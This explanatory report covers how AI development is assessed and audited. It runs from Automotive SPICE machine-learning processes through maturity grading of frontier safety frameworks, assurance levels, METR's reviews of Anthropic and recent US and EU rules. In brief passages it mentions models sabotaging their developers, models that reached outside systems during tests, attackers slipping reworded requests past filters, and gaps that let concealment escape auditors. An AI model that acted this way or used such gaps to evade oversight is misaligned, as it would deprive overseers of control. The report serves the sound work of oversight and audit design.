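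An assessment of these processes is more closely tied to the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is. The purpose of MLE.3 is to optimise the model so that it meets its requirements, and a team whose training is orderly but whose model never meets them has not achieved that purpose. But the supplier and its customer set the requirements, and Automotive SPICE does not specify, for example, a minimum detection rate for pedestrians.

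VDA QMC says that the assessment model covers what a team must achieve and leaves the methods to the team. MLE.3, for instance, requires a training approach but doesn't prescribe a specific one. The processes would also suit the hiring company quite well, because VDA QMC allows for projects that consist only of machine learning, and its examples of data characteristics and bias include gender and age.

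The processes fit general-purpose language models less well. MLE.4 requires an expected result for every test item, which is natural for a photograph with or without a pedestrian but much less so for a request to write an essay. The processes are also designed for developers who know the requirements before training, but developers of frontier models discover some of what their models can do only after training.

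Lami and Falcini (2026), in *Critical Analysis of ASPICE® 4.0 Machine Learning Engineering Process Requirements*, call these requirements a "first baseline" and offer their critique as input for improvements. Work on assessing AI systems more broadly has only begun. Dittmann (2026) lists a new working group, SPICE4AI, at intacs, which runs the certification scheme for SPICE assessors. The group is to develop guidelines for assessing AI systems within process assessments.

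### What version 4.1 changes

In April 2026 VDA QMC put out a preview of the next version. Balázs Harman, a member of the working group that writes the model, called it a "minor update" in a talk the following month (Harman (2026), in *Automotive SPICE 4.1*). VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), the preview itself, bears this out for machine learning, where it keeps the same four engineering processes and makes small changes to three of them:

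- In MLE.2, developers no longer have to set separate objectives for the computing resources that the model consumes. Resource consumption becomes one example of what they might analyse. They do have to document the reasons for their design decisions.
- MLE.3 loses a note advising developers to train in an environment that reflects the one in which the model will run.
- In MLE.4, the test approach must include pass/fail criteria.

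The change to MLE.4 is the most useful to an assessor because a supplier that fixes its pass mark in advance can't easily lower it after seeing the results.

VDA QMC has probably released version 4.1, though the evidence conflicts. *Automotive SPICE Guideline Edition_2026* (2026), VDA QMC's web shop page for the accompanying assessment guidelines, offers a third edition dated July 2026 and refers to 4.1 as already published. But intacs' *Gate4SPICE Event "Automotive SPICE 4.1"*, a notice for a meeting on 8 October, calls the release "forthcoming". The publisher's page deserves more weight, since the organisers may have written their notice months ahead. The final text may still differ from the preview.

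The guidelines may affect assessments more than the new version of the model does. According to Harman, they have a new chapter on how assessors should treat AI tools that help engineers. Such tools speed up development but bring their own risks, which the supplier's processes have to address. For instance, if an AI tool labels the pedestrian images, an assessor would want to know how the supplier checks the labels.

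### A worked example: training a model

Assessors visit the pedestrian-detection supplier and examine MLE.3, the training process. They find the following:

| Attribute | Finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Process performance | The team has a written training approach. Its data match the requirements, the trained model met the criteria for ending training, and the team passed the results to its colleagues. | Fully (90%) |
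| Performance management | The lead engineer set goals, assigned people, reserved computing time and checked progress weekly. When labelling ran three weeks late, nobody revised the schedule. | Largely (70%) |
| Work product management | Engineers keep data sets and models on a shared drive and often overwrite old versions. The records for the delivered model are complete because one engineer kept careful notes. Nobody reviews the settings before a training run. | Partially (40%) |

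The process reaches level 1 because process performance is at least Largely achieved. Level 2 requires Fully for process performance and at least Largely for the other two attributes. Work product management falls short of Largely, so the process stays at level 1. The rule applies to each attribute separately, so the average of the three percentages doesn't change the result, even though at 67% it is well within the Largely band.

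The late labelling does not affect the level 1 rating. In its plans for version 4.0, VDA QMC (2022) moved everything to do with planning to level 2, so a team without a schedule can still fully achieve process performance.

To reach level 2, the supplier has to raise work product management above 50%. Better scheduling would not help, even if it took performance management to 100%. The assessors would look for evidence such as:

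- a definition of what each product of training must contain, including the record of a training run
- a list of the items under control, with a version number for every data set, settings file and model
- a baseline for each delivered model, meaning a fixed record of the exact data, code and settings behind it
- a history of changes, with the names of those who approved them
- records of reviews, and of what the team corrected after them.

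Much of this could come from another process, configuration management (SUP.8), which covers version control, baselines and backups. VDA QMC allows assessors to use evidence from one process to rate another, provided the team uses it in the work under assessment. A new policy alone would not be enough, because a rating of "Largely achieved" requires significant achievement as well as a systematic approach. An assessor might pick a model from six months ago and ask an engineer to find the data behind it.

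The supplier will need version control if cars start failing to detect pedestrians at dusk. Without it, engineers may not be able to tell whether the fault came from the data, the settings or a change made the week before delivery. At level 1, they can answer such questions only as long as the engineer who kept careful notes still works there.

If the supplier then wants level 3, both level 2 attributes have to rise from Largely achieved to above 85%, and the two level 3 attributes have to be at least Largely achieved.

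A carmaker should ask for the ratings as well as the level. Another supplier could be at level 1 because its process performance is only 55%, and it would have much further to go. The carmaker should also ask which processes the assessors covered. Training can be at level 2 even if the model's requirements leave out people in wheelchairs. An assessor who examined only MLE.3 would probably miss this, because requirements are assessed under MLE.1.

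### Grading a frontier developer's forecasts

Without a customer's specification to use, a reviewer can rate a frontier developer's safety work against its safety framework, the company's own published rules for severe risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) suggests three ways to check whether a company keeps to its framework. The reviewer can grade the commitments as written, turn them into controls and check whether each is in place, or turn them into processes and grade how mature each one is.

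To check whether a company complies with its commitments, the company or a firm it hires first lists the processes those commitments require. It then describes what each process should look like at each level and sets a target level, often level 3, since not every process needs to work at the highest level. The reviewer grades each process, and if it meets the target, the company complies with the corresponding commitment.

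The example in the paper is a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of capability. A company might predict, for instance, when its models will be able to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, so that it can have safeguards ready in time. Homewood and colleagues apply a general scale from the Institute of Internal Auditors:

| Level | What it means for capability forecasting |
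|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | The company does little or no forecasting. |
| 2. Repeatable | It has described its process and repeats it, for example every quarter or after each release. Managers take some account of the forecasts. |
| 3. Defined & managed | It has described the process fully and follows it consistently. Forecasts allow for capabilities that emerge unexpectedly, and managers use them in all decisions on preparedness. |
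| 4. Sustained | It regularly seeks feedback from outsiders, has metrics for the accuracy of individuals and of the company, and updates its forecasts on new information. |
| 5. Optimized | Its accuracy is consistently as good as that of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Reviewers can recalculate the scores, and the company regularly reviews its techniques. |

The levels on this scale don't match those in ISO/IEC 33020. A company that makes no forecasts is at level 1 here, but ISO/IEC would put it at level 0 because its process doesn't achieve its purpose. Homewood and colleagues also mention CMMI, the successor to the Capability Maturity Model, as a scale that a company could adapt. Its five levels are initial, managed, defined, quantitatively managed and optimizing. CMMI and ISO/IEC both use "managed" for level 2, whereas the forecasting table uses it for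 level 3. A claim that a developer is "at level 3" therefore means little without the name of the scale.

Homewood and colleagues see three benefits in grading maturity. Staff can follow a defined process more easily than a vague commitment, reviewers can point to the parts of a process that need work, and the company has a reason to keep improving between reviews. Homewood and colleagues claim much the same first two benefits for controls, so the case for a scale rests mainly on continued improvement. That incentive weakens once a company reaches its target, because it then complies and the grade works like a pass.

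A better argument for the maturity scale is that, according to the table, a company whose managers ignore its forecasts can't reach level 3. A reviewer who tests the control "the company makes a forecast every quarter" can only answer yes or no, and would answer yes even if nobody read the forecasts. A control could cover this too, but someone would have to think of writing it.

Building the scale and bringing processes up to it would probably be expensive, and the expense would continue if the company had to keep improving to comply. Homewood and colleagues also worry that reviewers would favour improvements to processes over one-off fixes. If a former contractor can still open the files containing a model's parameters, for example, the company should close the account that day and improve its procedure for reviewing access later.

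The paper doesn't measure these costs and benefits, but its recommendations favour controls over maturity grading. It recommends controls, in a light or comprehensive version, for companies that want more than a minimal review. It doesn't recommend maturity grading at any of its three levels of ambition. It also notes that organisations rarely use maturity scales to check compliance, although such scales are common in software development.

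Another difficulty is that each company would write its own scale under Homewood and colleagues' proposal, so two developers could define level 3 differently and both reach it. By contrast, ISO/IEC 33020 fixes the attributes and the rule for every process, and Automotive SPICE also fixes the outcomes. A shared table would solve this problem, but developers whose frameworks contain different commitments would first have to agree on one.

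### Does level 4 suit AI development?

At level 4 of ISO/IEC 33020, the organisation collects data on how a process performs, works out the limits within which it normally varies, and looks for a specific cause when a result falls outside them. Engineers developed such statistical methods for factories, which make the same part thousands of times.

Some of the work in AI development repeats often enough. Suppose the pedestrian-detection supplier checks 400 labels from each week's batch and on average finds errors in 4% of them. The standard deviation from sampling alone is

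√(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 percentage point. With the usual limits of three standard deviations, the weekly error rate should stay between about 1% and 7%. If it reaches 9% one week, the supplier should look for a cause, such as new labelling instructions. Engineers usually want at least 20 samples before they trust limits of this kind, which means five months of weekly batches. If the supplier switches to a different labelling tool every three months, it never gets there, but it could check daily batches instead and have its limits within a month.

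It can't do the same for large training runs. A developer that trains three major models a year would need almost seven years to collect 20 results. By then, its latest models would have little in common with the first, and the limits would reflect methods the company had long since abandoned.

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. Reviewers can score them with the Brier score, which Homewood and colleagues give as an example of a metric that a reviewer could recalculate. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

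A few forecasts are weak evidence about the forecaster, however. Suppose a company gives ten capability milestones an 80% chance each, when the true chance is only 60%. If the milestones are independent, there is about a 17% chance that at least eight of them happen anyway, making this overconfident company look well calibrated or even cautious. Capability milestones are unlikely to be independent, since one advance in training methods can bring several forward together, so ten of them give a reviewer even less evidence than this calculation suggests.

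Level 4 can be defended by treating a new method as a known cause of variation. The company sets new limits after each change and in the meantime learns how much the change disrupted its work. This is reasonable for frequent tasks such as labelling and automated tests, but for rare tasks the method changes again before the company can set new limits.

The order of the levels is also a problem. ISO/IEC puts predictability below innovation, on the assumption that an organisation should stabilise a process before trying to improve it continually. A developer that replaces its training methods every few months, for good reasons, gets no credit for this on the scale. It can't reach level 5 without first reaching level 4, and level 3 is probably the highest it can reach in practice for its rarest and most important processes.

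Level 4 in the forecasting table is less demanding, despite having the same number. It requires accuracy metrics, outside feedback and quick updates to forecasts, for example when a new model gets nearly every question right on a benchmark that was meant to stay difficult for years. None of these requirements depends on stable variation, so a company could meet them in a year when all its methods changed. Level 5 requires consistent superforecaster-level accuracy, which raises the statistical problem again, because a company can show consistency only with a long record of forecasts whose outcomes are known.

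## Auditing frontier developers against their own safety commitments

The forecasting commitment that Homewood and colleagues grade is typical of those in frontier developers' safety frameworks. Homewood and colleagues report that twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published a framework by May 2025. Most frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI system, and describe what the company will do before it builds or releases a model that could cause such a catastrophe. Many researchers want auditors to check whether companies follow these frameworks, and to have much deeper access than a certification body has.

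They argue that general standards miss the most serious risks because the same text has to suit both a retailer with a chatbot and the company that trained the model behind it. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus unless certain safeguards are in place. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could confirm that the company had a procedure for this and followed it. But the standard doesn't require the auditor to ask whether the company's tests would have revealed the ability, whether the testers switched the safeguards off first, or whether staff were already using a more capable version internally. Answering these questions would take specialists weeks or months and require material that the company would never publish.

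In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that more transparency alone would solve the problem, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and outsiders would need experts to interpret them. They want frontier AI to have auditors like those in finance and other industries, who read private records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

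### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review. A compliance review checks whether a company keeps the promises in its safety framework. An adequacy review checks whether those promises, and the way the company carries them out, are enough to control the risk. For example, a company that promises to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge every six months complies if it tests on schedule. But if its models improve so fast that a dangerous one could be in use for months before the next test, the framework is inadequate, and a compliance review wouldn't reveal this.

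Homewood and colleagues deal only with compliance. This makes the reviewer's job easier, because most compliance questions can be answered without deciding how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. The drawback is that a company can pass easily by promising little, while a competitor that promises more risks failing.

Brundage and colleagues would give auditors the wider task of verifying a company's safety and security claims and also judging its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. This would expose a company whose framework had fallen well behind its competitors'. It would work less well against a weakness that all the leading companies share, since in such a young field best practice is largely whatever those companies do.

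### What the reviewer can see

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible sources into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public reports, organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | Who is formally responsible for what |
| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails, interviews with the people in charge of a process | Whether the controls exist, and what happened in a particular case |
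| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, message threads, walkthroughs of a task from start to finish | Whether people work the way the documents describe |
| Technical | Access to models, test results, monitoring systems, logs, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the safeguards do what the company claims |

For the promise about dangerous viruses, an organisation chart may show that the head of biosecurity has to approve each release, and an email may show that she approved the latest one. In an interview she might mention that she had an hour to read the results. Only a reviewer who can rerun the tests will find out whether the results were right.

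Deeper access costs more and puts more secrets at risk, so Homewood and colleagues offer companies three packages. The minimalist package uses only structural sources, the "more ambitious" one adds procedural sources and staff interviews, and the comprehensive one uses all four tiers. For the virus promise, a reviewer using the minimalist package would see the chart but not the email, and Homewood and colleagues concede that structural sources give limited assurance that a company complies.

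### From a promise to a control

Many commitments are too general to test as they stand. Homewood and colleagues propose that the company, or a firm it hires, first restate each commitment as an objective, a concrete outcome needed to keep the commitment. The company or firm then finds or designs controls that support that objective. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and reports any deviations.

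Their example concerns a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The objective is that the safety case stays accurate after the company deploys the model. It has five controls, and the reviewer answers yes or no to each:

- two team members have the job of monitoring the safety case
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback
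- the company reviews its threat model, its account of how someone could cause harm, every quarter
- the team holds a meeting about the safety case after each release.

A reviewer can check most of these in an afternoon. To check the quarterly review, for example, she might ask for the last four sets of minutes and see whether they are dated about three months apart.

But the company could pass all five controls with a safety case that is wrong. The team could meet after a release, agree that the argument no longer holds, and leave it unchanged, because none of the controls requires anyone to revise it or withdraw the model. The reviewer would do better to check the objective as well, for example by picking the most serious recent incident and asking where the safety case accounts for it.

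Finance and information security already use controls, so companies can adapt existing standards and hire people who know how to use them. But controls are expensive to write, and Homewood and colleagues warn that rigid ones could slow a company's response to new risks.

### Vague promises, silent staff and leaks

Some commitments are so loose that no behaviour could breach them. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply whether or not it consulted any external experts. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative".

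The proposed remedy is for companies to write commitments in if-then form, for example by stating which test results oblige them to consult experts. They could also say which sources they will use to update their security measures and who is responsible for doing so. Reviewers could help by listing every commitment that was too vague to check. All of this requires a company to accept stricter commitments than it has to.

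Employees may also keep things from the reviewer. They may fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or doubt that speaking up would change anything. Many also own shares in the company, which a successful release can make more valuable. The company's lawyers may worry that a record showing staff knew of a danger could later help a plaintiff prove negligence.

Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protection, clear instructions on what staff may share, and bonuses for compliance. Anonymity will be hard to preserve if only a few people at the company understand the safeguard. But Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers.

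A reviewer with deep access also becomes a security risk, because she learns where the company's defences are weak and how it trains its models. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure appears to cover outside firms in general, so it doesn't show how often reviewers cause leaks. The company can reduce the risk by logging every file a reviewer opens, dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything, keeping the most sensitive documents in a reading room, and vetting reviewers as it would its own staff.

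### Acting on the result

A review has little effect if the company can ignore it. In the minimalist package, the company commissions a review whenever it likes, does not delay anything if the reviewer finds a breach, and publicly acknowledges only that a review took place. It could cite the review as evidence of its commitment to safety even if the findings were severely critical.

In the other two packages, the company undergoes a review every 12 months and delays certain actions, such as releasing a model, until it complies in key areas. It publishes either the overall result or a summary report. Even under the comprehensive package, the company doesn't have to correct every breach before taking those actions. Homewood and colleagues consider requiring this, but fear it would be costly and leave the company too little flexibility.

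A weakness of annual reviews is that staff may behave better only for the few weeks around the reviewer's visit. Holding the review before each major release makes that period coincide with the highest risk. But a company can go a long time without a release, and problems could develop unseen in the meantime.

### Why one model is not enough

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still leave the public with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds. In each, someone reaches a wrong conclusion by treating one part as enough to judge the whole.

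The first is portfolio blindness. A frontier developer has many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors tend to examine the best-known one, which is often the best behaved. A favourable report on a company's chatbot gives the public no information about a stronger model that its engineers use to write code.

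Configuration drift can make an audit report misleading even when the company keeps the same model, because the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the tools it can use. An engineer who relaxes a filter or connects the model to a search engine may change what a malicious user can do with it. The auditor may also have examined a test configuration that never matched the one customers use.

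Safe components can also combine into an unsafe system. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests in a test of single messages. If an attacker has a program send 100 different wordings of the same request, and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Conversely, strong controls around a worrying model, such as a limit on repeated attempts, may keep the risk low. In either case, the auditor has to test the assembled system.

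The last kind, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its stored model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, comparatively exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters that the auditor praised. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen.

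To avoid these errors, an auditor would have to examine the company as a whole: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and the way it makes decisions. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, so if the company can't account for how some of its hardware was used, it may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed.

The four errors are good reasons not to generalise from a narrow audit, but such an audit can still be useful. A bank that wants to use one system may learn what it needs from an audit of that system, provided the auditor checks that the version audited is the one the bank will get.

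### Four levels of assurance

Few companies could undergo a complete audit today, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels justify more confidence in the auditor's conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart, written statements and a little other internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Feasible |
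| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; safety cases, computing records, samples of logs and training data; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
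| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout the company's infrastructure; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1 the auditor relies largely on what the company says. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirms that the audited models are the ones customers use. These checks are enough to catch carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively lying.

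The two upper levels drop that assumption. An AAL-3 auditor has a continuous view of major training runs and releases. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy parties who expect cheating, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for both assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Some obstacles are technical. For example, nobody yet has a reliable way to prove how a large company used all of its computing power. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

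The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they know the work but also have an interest in the demand for it. Even if the estimates are several times too low, a company that spends billions on computing could afford any of the four levels.

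### Conclusions that lapse

An audit conclusion about a frontier system can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how users access it. If one changes materially, the certification would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor reviews the system again.

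Suppose an auditor finds that a model can't carry out a cyberattack if it has no way to run code. Two weeks later, the company lets the model run code. The finding still holds for the old configuration, but the company can no longer cite it to customers of the new one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would remain valid after this change.

Brundage and colleagues propose assessing things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and serious incidents would each trigger a review. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, including filter settings and the model's behaviour.

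The hard part is deciding which changes count as material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. Customers will soon ignore suspensions if every filter adjustment triggers one, but if only a new model does, the certification is again vulnerable to configuration drift. The scheme also depends on companies announcing changes in advance, at least until auditors can reliably monitor systems themselves.

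### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in California that tests frontier models, has probably come closest to such audits in practice. It has reviewed several published reports in which Anthropic argues that the risks from its models are low.

The first review, in October 2025, covered the risk of sabotage, in which a model deliberately undermines the people it works for. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR (2025) asked for further evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times as a result. METR judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

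In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text, and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

The next review was much more critical. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed the danger that AI might speed up its own development by automating AI research. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about their use of models, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had framed them poorly. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that the report depended heavily on unpublished evidence, and that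 METR had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two parts of it under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept their conclusions.

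For the section on automated research, METR combined its review with an investigation inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

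METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

The August report had given the public a more reassuring picture. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly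 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and METR's own interval is far too wide to show whether the true figure was above or below 2. The public version left out Anthropic's doubt. That omission mattered for compliance because Anthropic's framework contains an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

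The public still can't check METR's reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The terms of the review allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

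The autumn investigation resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and number of interviews, but it had less access to systems than that level requires and dealt with only one question about the company.

### The White House accord

Anthropic chose to invite METR. In September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would all have outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the article later calls SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Three of the six had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

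The two-page accord describes four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

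The accord gave no dates, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the deadlines that the companies agreed with the government's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene the board committee.

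The auditors will therefore start work about a month before the companies have to settle what the auditors should check. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so the audit will be closer to a compliance review than to a judgement of whether the controls are adequate. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline, and the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit.

Nobody can enforce these commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority either. A company that missed the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

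### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when the company releases a new frontier model, it must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the law doesn't require the company to hire an auditor. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

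The penalty may even make frameworks harder to audit. A company that can be fined for breaking a precise promise has a reason to make vague ones instead of the if-then commitments that Homewood and colleagues recommend.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the Californian law and doesn't require an outside audit either, but it does create a state office to oversee the developers. Brundage and colleagues find that both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

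The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate such a model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe enough or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The outsiders don't audit the company, which itself assesses whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has complied with it. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from the company and, if that isn't enough, do its own evaluation of the model.

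## The case for judging the AI system and not the process

Under the EU's Code of Practice, outsiders evaluate the model while the company assesses its own conduct. Many safety engineers would likewise base certificates on tests of the system, or on a safety case for it. An employer that buys the hiring company's ranking model wants to know whether it ranks people fairly, and a complete set of release records doesn't show whether it does.

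### Why look at the product

John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, made this argument about software in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001). Standards at the time required stricter development methods for software that could do more harm, on the assumption that stricter methods meant fewer dangerous failures. McDermid objected that there was little evidence for this assumption, and wanted developers to produce evidence about the particular program instead. A US National Research Council committee chaired by the computer scientist Daniel Jackson argued similarly in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that developers should state which properties they claim for a system, and in what environment, and then support each claim. The committee thought good process was necessary but not sufficient. It was necessary partly because nobody can trust evidence from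 a chaotic project.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor has little basis for failing the hiring company because it overlooked warehouse applicants who write in a second language. But a tester could run a few thousand suitable CVs through the model and find out in an afternoon whether it gives these applicants lower scores, whatever the company's manual contains.

In machine learning, a good process is even weaker evidence of a good product. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google trained sets of models in the same way, changing only the random numbers that start the training. The models did about equally well on the standard test but differed under new conditions. For example, some eye-scan models did much worse than others on images from a new type of camera. An auditor of the process would have had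 no reason to prefer one model to another.

### Safety cases

A developer writing a safety case has to explain why the system is safe, which neither a test report nor a process certificate requires. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry had recommended that each operator show a regulator how it controlled the hazards of its own installation.

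The supplier of the pedestrian-detection model might claim that a car will stop for anyone in the road at up to 50 km/h. That claim depends on several narrower ones: the model detects people in all the conditions in which the car drives, the software notices when the camera is dirty, and the brakes respond in time. The supplier attaches evidence to each, and a reviewer looks for the claim with the weakest evidence. If the test images include nobody lying down, the first narrower claim is unsupported.

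*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that a frontier model is safe. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it will stop working as models become more capable.

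Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. An RAF Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, had a safety case that should have identified the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. When the people writing a safety case want the system approved, the case needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it.

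### Testing a facial emotion recogniser

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald took a small AI system through a product-level assessment from beginning to end. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam records a visitor's face and a film changes course according to the emotion the system detects. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, with assessment questions on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed reliability and fairness but lacked time for other dimensions that carried the same medium risk.

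The team had earlier found shortcomings in the installation's original software, EmoPy, but could not fix them because nobody maintained it any more. They therefore built an equivalent model, tested it, improved it and assessed it again. Both versions classify faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise.

| | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
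| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence in its predictions | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

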